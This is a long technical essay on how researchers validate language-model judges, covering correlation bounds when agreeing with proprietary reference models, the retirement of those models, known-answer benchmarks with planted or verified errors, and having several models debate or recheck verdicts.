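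The first Prometheus shows the same pattern on direct assessment. On FLASK, Prometheus-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with human raters about equally well, with correlations of 0.449 and 0.450. On Feedback Bench, their correlations were 0.860 and 0.594. Someone choosing between the two by Feedback Bench would see a large difference that does not appear in their agreement with human raters on ordinary chatbot responses.

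These tests are still useful. A high score on new items generated in the same way as the training data shows that the training worked, and Kim and colleagues label these benchmarks as in-domain and report the others separately. A user who wants to imitate GPT-4's grading at a lower price would be right to prefer a test of agreement with GPT-4. But a high score on such tests is not evidence that the evaluator recognises good responses.

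### Why agreement does not carry over

Benchmarks with fresh responses avoid this circularity, but the argument still has a gap. Let r1 be the correlation between the evaluator and the reference model, and r2 the correlation between the reference model and people. Fairly high values of r1 and r2 guarantee little about how well the evaluator correlates with people, as a short derivation shows.

Rescale all three sets of scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the evaluator's scores E, the reference model's R and the human scores H. Then E and H each split into a part that R predicts and a remainder that it does not:

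E = r1·R + √(1 − r1²)·U

H = r2·R + √(1 − r2²)·V

U and V are the remainders, also rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and neither correlates with R. Multiplying the two lines and averaging over all the items gives the correlation between the evaluator and people:

r(E,H) = r1·r2 + √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²))·r(U,V)

The last term, r(U,V), is the correlation between the remainders. Neither r1 nor r2 constrains it, so it could be anything from −1 to 1. The evaluator's correlation with people is therefore within √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²)) of r1·r2.

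For Prometheus-2-8x7B on FLASK, r1 is 0.659 and r2 is 0.679. Their product is 0.447 and the square root is 0.552, so the correlation with people could be anywhere from about −0.10 to 1.00. A positive correlation is guaranteed only if r1² + r2² exceeds 1, and here the sum is 0.90. Even two correlations of 0.9 guarantee only 0.62, and two of 0.95 guarantee about 0.80. This problem doesn't arise with the factory's thermometers because each comparison leaves an error of only a fraction of a degree.

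Even an evaluator that copied GPT-4-1106 exactly would have a correlation of only 0.679 with people, because r1 would be 1 and the square root term would be zero. It would reproduce all of GPT-4's errors as well as its good judgments.

Defenders of proprietary references can reply that this range includes extreme cases that rarely occur. The correlation with people on FLASK was 0.555, somewhat above the 0.447 that unrelated remainders would give. This reply is fair, and it is a reason to expect moderate agreement with people in similar cases. But researchers know the 0.555 figure only because people had scored the FLASK responses.

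The derivation also requires r1 and r2 to describe the same responses and the same criterion. Bavaresco and colleagues found that a model's agreement with people varies widely by task, so r2 from one task doesn't reliably predict r2 on another. The method is most attractive when human ratings are scarce, which is also when its central assumption is hardest to check. For example, a publisher who turns to a proprietary model because nobody has rated clarity for seven-year-olds has no r2 for that criterion, and without it the formula gives no range.

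### Whether trained evaluators generalise

An evaluator that has learned to judge quality from its proprietary teacher should be able to handle tests that other people designed. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) checked this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* with four early open evaluators, including the first Prometheus. Each had matched GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on its own developers' test, and the researchers also ran it on the tests built for the other three.

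Prometheus-13B reached correlations of 0.864 and 0.869 on the two parts of its own test, well above GPT-4-1106's 0.742 and 0.743. It did much worse on two pairwise tests that other teams had built for their evaluators, JudgeLM and PandaLM, choosing correctly 24.6% of the time on the first and 29.0% on the second, against 84.2% and 75.8% for GPT-4. Prometheus had not been trained to compare pairs, so the researchers also had it score each response separately and compared the scores. Its accuracy rose to 54.2% and 45.3%, still far below GPT-4's. GPT-4 had supplied the labels for the JudgeLM test, which may have raised its accuracy there, but people had labelled the PandaLM test.

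Changing the instructions made little difference. When Huang and colleagues prompted the smaller Prometheus-7B to judge factual accuracy specifically, it was right on 44.5% to 51.0% of items across three sets, slightly worse than with its original, general prompt. GPT-4 was right on 72.0% to 84.5%. When the worse response in a pair was longer or more polished, Prometheus-7B picked the better one in only 17% to 33% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing.

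In the most revealing experiment, the researchers trained DeBERTa, a small model that sorts text into categories and does not write feedback, on the Prometheus data. It reached correlations of 0.835 and 0.813 on the Prometheus test, also above GPT-4's. Beating GPT-4 on that test evidently does not require a general ability to evaluate. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned evaluators work as classifiers for the task they were trained on.

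The remedy was to have the open evaluator grade everything and GPT-4 regrade the cases where the open evaluator's confidence was low. This matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost.

Part of the criticism does not apply to Prometheus 2, which can both score a response from 1 to 5 and choose between two responses, and which did reasonably well on data it wasn't trained on. It still supports only those two formats, and Kim and colleagues concede that open models lose flexibility when they train on one or two formats.

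Even an evaluator that generalises across today's tests may judge new models' answers less accurately. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of answers to mathematics problems. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, so no rater's opinion affected the labels. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems at the first attempt, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

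Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Part of that drop could be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on them, so the age of the training data mattered too. Judges trained on newer answers performed well on older ones. All the judges also lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training.

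Singh and colleagues' finding is relevant to Prometheus 2, although they did not test it. The responses in Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench came from WizardLM, Vicuna, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo, all long obsolete. An evaluator's agreement with GPT-4 on those responses is weak evidence of how well it would grade a model from 2026.

### Retired reference models

Researchers can't update the evidence by repeating the comparison, because the reference models are being retired. Prometheus 2 relied on three of them. OpenAI's list of withdrawn models, *Deprecations*, gives March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4-1106. Another entry gives a date in October for the same model, but a user pointed out in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, that it was already gone. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4-0613 to shut down on October 23, 2026, and by November no longer listed it among upcoming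 shutdowns.

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus on January 5, 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Paying users can still talk to it on the Claude website, and researchers can request access for their own programs. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every model.

Newer reference models will not last long either. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, about 16 months after the date on its first GPT-5 version. It will shut down GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.5 will follow on January 22.

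The labels these proprietary models produced still exist, so new evaluators can still be tested on Preference Bench. But nobody can use GPT-4-1106 to score a current model's responses, so nobody can check whether Prometheus 2 would agree with it on them. Switching to a newer reference model changes the standard, even within one family. On Feedback Bench, scores from GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4-0613 had a correlation of only 0.753.

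In 2023 Kim and colleagues argued against grading with GPT-4 partly because users can't control changes to its versions, and the same objection applies to using it as the reference. The retirement of proprietary models strengthens their case for open evaluators. Anyone who downloaded Prometheus 2 can still run it and use it as a rough substitute for a grader that is no longer available.

### Proprietary references in 2026

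Researchers still check judges against the strongest available models, usually alongside human labels. For example, the judge in *AMA-Bench* agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of answers.

Yes-or-no verdicts allow tighter conclusions than correlations do. Suppose two raters disagree on a share d of the items, and the first is wrong on a share e. The second is wrong when it disagrees with a correct verdict from the first or agrees with an incorrect one, so its error rate lies between |d − e| and d + e. If researchers knew that GPT-5.4 was wrong on at most 5% of these answers, then disagreement on 7.2% would mean that the judge was wrong on at most 12.2%. A proprietary reference is most useful when agreement with it is close and its error rate on the same items is known and small.

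The AMA-Bench paper does not report GPT-5.4's error rate against the human labels. Given the judge's own error rate of 7.3%, GPT-5.4 could have been wrong on anywhere from 0.1% to 14.5% of the answers. It could be almost perfect or about twice as error-prone as the judge, so its agreement with the judge adds little to the human check. DeepSeek-v3.2 disagreed with the judge on 15.3% of answers and must have been wrong on at least 8.0%, so it was at least slightly less accurate than the judge it was meant to check.

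AMA-Bench concludes instead from the comparison that its ranking of memory systems does not depend much on the choice of judge. The sample gives little support for this because one model wrote all the answers, leaving no ranking to compare. Having GPT-5.4 grade answers from several memory systems would test this directly.

A second study shows that a judge's measured agreement can depend on whether the reference is human or proprietary. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated why language models produce such similar stories and poems. They used Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, to judge whether thousands of unusual continuations still made sense. Three of the researchers graded 100 texts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.759. The judge matched human labels 80.9% of the time but GPT-5.4 only 73.4% of the time. The gap was wider on F1, which combines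 the share of valid texts that a judge accepts with the share of accepted texts that are valid. The judge's F1 was 79.6% against the human labels and 61.5% against GPT-5.4.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues take these results to suggest that the judge can approximate both human judgment and GPT-5.4. The claim about human judgment is reasonable for a study that needs only rough labels, but the claim about GPT-5.4 is generous, since the two models gave different verdicts on more than a quarter of the texts. The judge would have looked considerably worse if it had been compared only with GPT-5.4 instead of with the human labels. If both comparisons covered the same 100 texts, GPT-5.4 differed from the human labels on between 7.5% and 45.7% of them. The researchers could have calculated the exact figure by comparing GPT-5.4's verdicts with the human labels they already had.

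## The case for test items with known answers

Whenever a judge disagrees with its reference rater, its agreement score falls, even if the judge was right. Suppose one solution to an algebra problem is correct but terse, and another is wrong but neatly laid out. If a hurried annotator prefers the neat one, an accurate judge loses a point, and a judge that also favors neat layout gains one. Replacing the annotator with GPT-5.4 only changes whose mistakes affect the score. Known-answer tests avoid this problem by using items whose correct verdict doesn't depend on any rater's opinion. In the algebra example, only one solution gives the right value of x, so a judge that prefers the other is wrong even if a rater agrees with it.

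Tests with known answers are most useful where human raters are weakest. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that crowd workers can tell whether a response follows instructions and reads well, but often cannot check a difficult proof or program in the time they have. They may then favour the longer or more plausible answer. A known-answer test can also show that a judge is more accurate than human raters, which measuring its agreement with them cannot. It also shows which errors the judge missed, whereas a figure of 80% agreement with people on customer-service replies does not show whether the judge overlooks wrong prices or rude openings.

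Researchers establish the correct verdict in three main ways. They verify answers that models have already given, introduce a known flaw into a good response, or instruct a model to write one better and one worse response.

### Verifying existing answers

JudgeBench starts from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions on which it gave both correct and incorrect answers, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because both answers come from the same model, a judge cannot succeed by preferring one model's style. Correct and incorrect answers also have almost the same average length.

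The automatic checkers sometimes rejected a correct solution because of its format. Pairing that solution with an accepted one would produce two correct answers, and a judge could pick the "right" one by noticing the formatting. The researchers therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, also check each solution, and discarded any response where the two checks disagreed. The finished test has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

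Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and failed the pair if it contradicted itself. GPT-4o was right on 50.9% of pairs with a plain prompt and on 56.6% with one that told it to solve the problem first. With the second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and o3-mini, a later reasoning model, scored 80.9%. The two original Prometheus 2 evaluators scored 34.9% and 40.3%, and a later version of the larger one scored 39.4%. These scores are all better than chance, because a judge that flipped a coin each time would contradict itself on half the pairs and score 25%, not the 50% that Tan and colleagues use as the chance level. The main weakness of Prometheus 2 was inconsistency, since the smaller model's two verdicts conflicted on 52.3% of pairs.

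The researchers also had the models solve the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6%, close to its accuracy as a judge, but the two rates differed within individual subjects. It was better at judging mathematics than at doing it (75.0% against 58.9%) and worse at judging code than at writing it (59.5% against 73.8%).

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of task. It is designed for reward models, which give each response a numerical score that developers use to train other models, but it can also test ordinary judges. On most items, the judge must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Each of the six subsets has its own method for deciding which responses are correct.

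| Subset | Items | How the researchers established the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether each response was accurate; people made spot checks |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u"; people checked that the response was otherwise sound |
| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote among answers produced candidates; people checked every item |
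| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written criteria; people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | A model answered a slightly altered request, making its response off-topic; people checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote questions with several correct answers and checked them by hand |

The Ties subset includes requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good evaluator should score every correct answer above every incorrect one and give correct answers, such as red and green, similar scores.

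Some of these labels depend more on opinion than others. A program can establish beyond dispute that a response contains the letter "u", but the labels for a quarter of the items rely on two language models agreeing about the facts. If both models made the same factual error, a judge that got the fact right would lose a point.

The best reward model averaged 84.1% across the six subsets, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 79.5%. The subset on precise instructions was the hardest, with a top score of 66.3%. To test whether the scores predicted anything useful, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The scores predicted training results less well. In experiments with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified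 some poor ones, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good models. Some high scorers did not help at all, because they came from a different model family than the model in training.

### Damaging a good response

Most requests have no answer that a program can check, but researchers can make a good response worse and check whether the judge rates the worse version lower. The simplest way to do this is with mechanical edits. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes five short functions that cut off the end of a response, shuffle its sentences, change its numbers, delete its names or repeat some of its sentences. These functions work in all of its languages and don't use a model. Repeating sentences makes a response longer but no better, so a judge that rates the padded version higher is rewarding length.

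Other designs target more specific skills. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) rewrites a response so that it clearly violates the grading criteria but keeps its topic and structure. A reliable judge should then reverse its verdict. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) changes a fact in the source documents, so that an answer faithful to the originals is no longer correct. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) damages the reasoning and the final answer of mathematical solutions separately. If a judge rejects a solution with broken steps but an intact final answer, it must have assessed the steps.

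*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest early test of this kind. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then damaged its answers in 22 ways, such as misspelling words, reversing a fact, ignoring a required format or using the wrong formula. Graduate students compared every damaged answer with the original and kept it only if it deserved a lower score. The final set of 2,400 altered answers included 516 controls with harmless changes, mostly paraphrases.

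The table shows the percentage of altered answers that the judge did not penalize. In tests without a reference answer, this means the judge's score did not change, and in tests with one, it means the judge gave the altered answer full marks. Lower numbers are better in the four middle columns, and higher numbers are better in the last.

| Judge | Long-form writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless changes |
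|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, simple prompt | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, detailed criteria | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 96 |
| Claude 3 Opus, simple prompt | 74 | 84 | 75 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with reference | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 63 |
| Prometheus 2, with reference | 51 | 62 | 53 | 12 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B, with reference | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 13 |

GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the proprietary models that researchers were then using as references, missed most of the planted errors other than those in reasoning. A test with only damaged answers would have ranked Llama 3 70B first, but the controls in the last column of the table show that it rarely gave full marks to anything. Detailed criteria seemed to make GPT-4-Turbo's scores steadier when the changes were harmless, but it also overlooked more errors.

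More recent judges also miss planted errors, at least in long and complicated material. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on the work of research agents, AI systems that search for sources over many steps and write a report. A model planted a specific fault, such as a claim that the evidence did not support, in one step of the agent's record or one passage of its report. Two people with graduate-level expertise then confirmed that the fault was present, that the original lacked it, and that the edit had caused no other major problem; their agreement had a kappa of 0.86.

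The judge scored the original and the edited version separately and succeeded only if the original scored higher. The best results were 45.7% on faults in reasoning, 54.5% on faults in the use of tools and 47.5% on faults in the final report. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 19.3% on reasoning. Part of the difficulty was finding the fault, since GPT-5.4's accuracy on the agents' process rose from 37.1% to 55.7% when it scored individual steps instead of the whole record. This suggests that scoring by step is a practical remedy, although the judge still failed on more than four in ten faults.

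### Checking a text against itself

A test item can have a known answer without containing an error. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) used the fact that a text is consistent with itself unless it contains a contradiction. They wanted GPT-3.5-Turbo to measure how faithfully seven systems had summarised BBC news articles. In one method, the model listed the facts in a summary and checked each against the article. In the other, it wrote yes-or-no questions about the summary, with an answer key, then answered them first from the summary and again from the article.

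To test these methods, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo check the summary's facts against the summary itself, so every fact should come out as true. They also had it answer questions using the summary, and its answers should always match the answer key. A perfect evaluator would therefore score 1.0 on both checks, and no human labels are needed. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged between 0.865 and 0.931 on the fact check and between 0.833 and 0.872 on the questions, depending on which system had written the summaries.

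These figures show how much to trust the original measurements. On the question method, the seven systems' consistency scores ranged only from 0.788 to 0.831. The evaluator's own shortfall from a perfect score was at least 0.128, about three times that range, so Gilhuly and Shahzad caution against ranking the systems. The BBC's own summaries scored 0.620, which is low enough for the difference to be credible. (Their writers often included details that were not in the article.)

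The fact check measures false alarms but not missed errors, so an evaluator that called every statement true would score a perfect 1.0. It therefore works best alongside summaries with planted errors. The question method is less vulnerable to this problem because its answer key can contain both yes and no.

### Pairs made to order for any criterion

Developers often want to judge qualities for which no test exists, such as whether a shopping assistant is friendly. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) presents a method for making a test for a chosen criterion without human labels. People find it hard to score consistently on an absolute scale, so PADMÉ only compares which of two conversations a person and the judge each prefer. The judge still scores each conversation separately, as it would in use, and PADMÉ treats the higher-scoring one as the judge's preference. A tie counts as a mistake because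 it does not help a developer choose.

The method then has four steps.

1. The developer supplies tasks and describes the criterion. Chang and colleagues used 375 customer-service tasks from airlines, banks, shops and telecom companies, and three criteria: friendliness, clarity and whether the agent resolved the problem. This gave 1,125 combinations.
2. A small model writes two sets of instructions for each combination, aimed at two different levels of quality from "bad", "ok" and "good". For friendliness, a bad agent might receive instructions to be cold and brief.
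3. An agent carries out the task twice with a simulated customer, once under each set of instructions. The conversation aimed at the higher level becomes the known better one.
4. Two small models, which cannot see the instructions, compare the conversations in random order. If either prefers the supposedly worse one, the pair is out, and the agent tries again up to twice.

The filters are necessary because instructions don't always work. An agent may stay polite when told to be cold, or a "good" agent may get stuck halfway through a refund. After retries, the process yielded 1,000 pairs for $23.63, or about 2.4 cents each.

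Six people checked 150 pairs from the first attempt, with three people on each pair. The majority agreed with the intended label on 73.3% of all pairs and on 84.6% of the 104 pairs that passed both filters. Nearly all of this improvement came from the first filter, which rejected 36 pairs, only 14 of which had labels that the majority agreed with. The second filter rejected ten pairs, and the majority agreed with the label on eight of them.

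The people often disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 before filtering, and they were unanimous on about half of the pairs. Replacing one of the three people with the intended label raised alpha on the pairs left after filtering from 0.383 to an average of 0.496. The intended labels therefore agreed with the panel better than its individual members did, although all six people worked at the same company as the researchers.

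Chang and colleagues then tested 25 judges. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 85.1%, and the small Qwen3-4B scored lowest, at 36.8%. A judge that always sided with the human majority would have scored 84.6% on the checked pairs, so differences between judges near that level may have little to do with human preferences. Ties also complicate the ranking, because Qwen3-4B gave equal scores to 56.9% of pairs. When it scored the two conversations differently, it was right about 85% of the time, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 5. It may have separated only the easy pairs, but its low score mostly reflects its many ties. A developer might improve such a judge considerably by having it use a finer scale.

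One criterion, whether the agent resolved the customer's problem, can also be checked independently, because the customer-service tasks come with a program that measures whether the agent completed them. Across the 329 pairs for this criterion, the program scored the supposedly better conversation higher in 49, lower in nine and the same in 271. Resolution includes things the program may not measure, such as explaining why a request is not allowed, but the difference between the "better" conversation and the other is often fairly subtle.

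### Setting the flaw in advance

A judge can pick the better response for a bad reason. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) guard against this by deciding three things before a model writes anything: which of two conversations will be worse, which turn will contain its only flaw, and what kind of flaw it will be. The judge must identify all three to get credit.

The seven kinds of flaw are typical of long conversations. The assistant may contradict itself, evade the question, answer unclearly, invent an answer, forget an earlier instruction, fail to ask what an ambiguous question means, or refuse a question it could answer. Each conversation is about a document from machine learning, biomedicine or finance.

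GPT-5.5 wrote the good and flawed conversations separately, from matching outlines. Planting the flaw in a copy of the good conversation would be simpler, but the flaw would then be the only difference, and a judge could find it by comparing the two line by line. Both conversations put the assistant in the same difficult situation. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer, a bank customer might ask in both conversations about a fee that the document doesn't mention. One assistant admits that it doesn't know, and the other makes up a figure.

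GPT-5.5 also checked, in three stages, that the outlines made sense, that the flaw appeared in the right turn and nowhere else, and that the document supported every other claim. Its task was easier than the judge's because it knew where the flaw should be. Of 1,200 planned pairs, 821 passed.

Tang and colleagues then removed 118 pairs on which all 21 judges succeeded or all failed, since these could not help rank the judges. They inspected 120 of the remaining 703 pairs themselves and found problems with 17. Some contained an unintended second flaw, and in others the flaw fitted more than one category. Most of the problems were among the pairs that judges found hardest, so after removing the 17, they also removed the hardest 5% of the rest, which left 652.

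This last step is debatable, because a pair that nearly every judge gets wrong may have a faulty label or may expose a weakness the judges share, and finding such weaknesses is one of the main reasons to use known answers. In a separate experiment, a small model trained on the hardest fifth of pairs reached less than half the accuracy of one trained on the easiest three-fifths. Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence of faulty labels, though a small model might also learn poorly from hard examples with correct labels. The ranking stayed almost the same when they put the hardest pairs back.

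They ranked the judges with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each judge a strength and each pair a difficulty. A judge with strength θj gets a pair with difficulty θq right with this probability:

P(correct) = θj / (θj + θq)

They converted these values to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which 400 points means a tenfold difference in odds. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1,867, and gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. On a pair rated 1,500, the formula gives Gemini a 93% chance of success and gpt-oss-20b about 1%. The weaker judges also tended to label far too many flaws as evasion, an error that a percentage of agreement would not reveal to a developer.

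### Planted errors and natural ones

An error that a researcher plants may be easier or harder to notice than one that a model makes by accident. JudgeBench and RankJudge provide some evidence of a difference. Tan and colleagues built a second version of JudgeBench from the natural errors of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's answers to 44.8% on its own. In RankJudge, where the errors are deliberate, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each ranked higher when judging conversations they had written themselves. When Claude wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, Claude rose from eleventh place to third and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, while the other 19 judges barely moved. Models may be better at recognising flaws they have planted than their own accidental mistakes, although the two tests differ in other ways too.

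Researchers plant errors mainly because natural ones are hard to control. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives this reason for inserting wrong calculations and false premises into otherwise correct solutions. The study tested whether people could locate an error, which required knowing exactly where it was. To keep planted faults realistic, Wang and colleagues compared their list with failures that research agents had produced on their own. They acknowledge that no list is complete and describe their test as a complement to human audits of natural errors.

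The objection that planted errors are artificial weakens the evidence from a passed test more than the evidence from a failed one. A judge that overlooks a reversed fact in a short answer has a real weakness, whether the error was planted or natural. But a judge may catch every planted error and still miss kinds that the test's designers didn't think to include.

### Taste and tone

No program can determine whether a eulogy is moving. JudgeBench leaves out such qualities, and Gilhuly and Shahzad say their idea of comparing a text with itself does not extend to style, where many different results are acceptable.

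Known-answer tests can be partly extended to qualities such as friendliness by generating pairs in which one conversation is meant to be better. An agent told to be warm should usually seem friendlier than one told to be cold, and the 25 judges in PADMÉ did better on friendliness (79.5% on average) than on clarity (62.0%) or resolving the problem (67.9%). But the researchers confirmed the labels by asking people which conversation was better, so the labels still relied partly on human opinion. The contrast within each pair also has to be large. Judges did worse on pairs of "ok" and "good" conversations (63.4%) than on "bad" and "good" ones (73.6%), and choosing between two good eulogies is more like the harder comparison. For such choices, known-answer tests can rule out a judge that misses obvious coldness, but agreement with readers is still more direct evidence.

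### Tests that wear out

A fixed test becomes less useful once judges do well on it or learn from its contents, because high scores then stop indicating quality. Tan and colleagues report that the best reward models reached 97% on the mathematics and coding parts of the original RewardBench, probably because developers had trained them on some of the same data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results when used in training.

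In response, RewardBench 2 took about 70% of its prompts from unpublished questions by real users and checked them for overlap with twenty common benchmarks. Leading models scored around 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Using new questions only delays the problem, because they become public too.

Publishing the method along with the items gives lasting protection against memorisation, because others can then make new items. Anyone can run PADMÉ again with new tasks for a few dollars or give RankJudge new documents, and JudgeBench's method can turn any new set of checkable questions into pairs. A judge cannot have memorised conversations that did not exist when its developers trained it. It could still learn a generator's habits, such as how GPT-5.5 usually writes an evasive answer, so it helps to change the generating model as well.

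### Confirming that the construction worked

Someone still has to check that a planted error is an error. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes described a mistake convincingly but did not add it to the answer. Mechanical edits need checking too, since deleting the last sentence of a response may remove its conclusion or only a pleasantry such as "I hope this helps!"

In specialised fields, the check requires expertise. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) plants errors in medical answers and counts only those that could plausibly change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A program and a judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, screen the errors, and clinicians review them. The researchers criticise such judges as unstable in the same study, so using one here may seem circular, but they argue that its task is much narrower. They also inspected the model's reasoning.

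That reply also applies to human checkers, who can more easily confirm that a particular sentence contradicts its source than decide which of two long reports is better. The two people who checked the faults in Time to REFLECT agreed with a kappa of 0.86, while the people who compared whole conversations for PADMÉ averaged 0.35. The comparison is rough because the materials were different, but it suggests that known-answer tests rely on human judgment where it is most dependable. People also need to check each item only once. After the students had vetted the 2,400 altered answers, researchers could use them to test any number of judges, whereas each new set of model outputs needs new human ratings.

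## The case for having other models re-evaluate the verdicts

If a language model compares two chatbots on 50,000 questions, a person who spent two minutes checking each verdict would need about ten months of full-time work. Other models could check them all in a day. Kim and colleagues suggested such re-evaluation pipelines in the Prometheus 2 paper.

One argument for re-evaluation is that criticising a verdict may be easier than producing one. Suppose a judge compares two responses to a question about a tenancy and prefers A because B states the wrong notice period. The judge had to search both responses for every kind of fault, but a model checking the verdict can start by looking up the notice period in the contract. Narrower tasks seem to help. In *Time to REFLECT*, GPT-5.4 caught more of the faults planted in agents' work when it scored single steps instead of the whole record. Checking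 has less of an advantage when the judge has overlooked something, because the judge's explanation doesn't indicate where to look.

The approach could also save people's time. If several models check every verdict and agree on 90% of them, people need to read only the other 10%. This is safe if the models rarely agree on a wrong verdict. A reasonable argument for expecting this is that different companies train their models on different data and in different ways, so the models should make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts and err independently. All three are right on 51.2% of the items and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time.

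### Debate among models

*Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* (Chern, Chern et al., 2024) builds on these ideas with ScaleEval, a method that produces reference verdicts for testing judges on tasks that nobody has labelled. A user supplies questions, pairs of responses and a criterion such as helpfulness. Three models, originally GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, read each pair independently. Each names the better response, or neither, and explains its choice in up to 150 words. Each then reads the other two explanations and keeps or changes its verdict, a step that can repeat for several rounds. If the three agree, their verdict becomes the reference label. If they still disagree after the last round, a person reads their arguments and decides.

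To test the method, seven students with relevant expertise made 120 comparisons, 30 in each of four areas. The table shows how often ScaleEval and each of its three models agreed with the students, averaged over three pairs of chatbots. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would agree 33% of the time.

| Area and criterion | ScaleEval | GPT-4-Turbo alone | Claude 2 alone | GPT-3.5-Turbo alone |
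|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming, helpfulness | 67% | 59% | 46% | 41% |
| Coding, interpretability | 80% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Mathematics, reasoning | 83% | 68% | 41% | 39% |
| Writing, creativity | 73% | 66% | 43% | 42% |

Two weak judges and one better one, all now long obsolete, did better together than the best of them alone in 11 of the 12 combinations of area and chatbot pair. The gain over GPT-4-Turbo was largest in mathematics, where one model can point out another's arithmetic error, and about half as large in brainstorming and writing. This fits the idea that criticism helps most when it can be checked. Some of the gain may be due to the person who settled the deadlocks, since ScaleEval's labels include those decisions.

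Chern and colleagues used the labels to rank judges, and GPT-4-Turbo came first with an average agreement of 78%. But GPT-4-Turbo had helped to make the labels. For one pair of chatbots, they report agreement with both ScaleEval and the experts on the same four combinations of area and criterion. GPT-4-Turbo matched ScaleEval's labels 76% of the time and the experts 65% of the time. Claude 2 scored 56% and 44%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo 56% and 38%. All three scored at least 11 points higher against ScaleEval's labels, which came from debates they had taken part in.

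Debate also weakens the argument from independence. Three models that independently reach the same verdict provide three pieces of evidence if their errors are unrelated. If two of them change their verdicts after reading the third's explanation, the consensus may only show that the explanation was persuasive.

### A model that compares whole evaluations

Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, gave a more recent model a harder checking task. Their system, EvalAgent, writes complete evaluations for AI agents, from choosing what to measure to writing the code and reporting the results. They tested whether its evaluations were better than those of another system that also planned first but lacked EvalAgent's built-in guidance on evaluation. No answer key exists for this question, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the evaluations as a "meta-evaluator".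 It could open files and read the plans, the code and the records of what the tested agents had done.

The meta-evaluator compared the two evaluations on five criteria, choosing a winner or calling a tie on each. A win earned the criterion's full weight, a tie earned half, and the evaluation with the higher total won overall. Three experts compared the same 40 pairs without knowing which system had produced which evaluation. Their agreement with one another was very high (kappa = 0.923).

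| Criterion | Weight | Meta-evaluator matched the expert majority |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the metrics | 30% | 39 of 40 |
| Meeting the user's requirements | 15% | 38 of 40 |
| Quality of the code | 25% | 29 of 40 |
| Match between plan and code | 15% | 24 of 40 |
| Quality of the plan | 15% | 20 of 40 |
| All five criteria | | 150 of 200 |
| Overall winner | | 39 of 40 |

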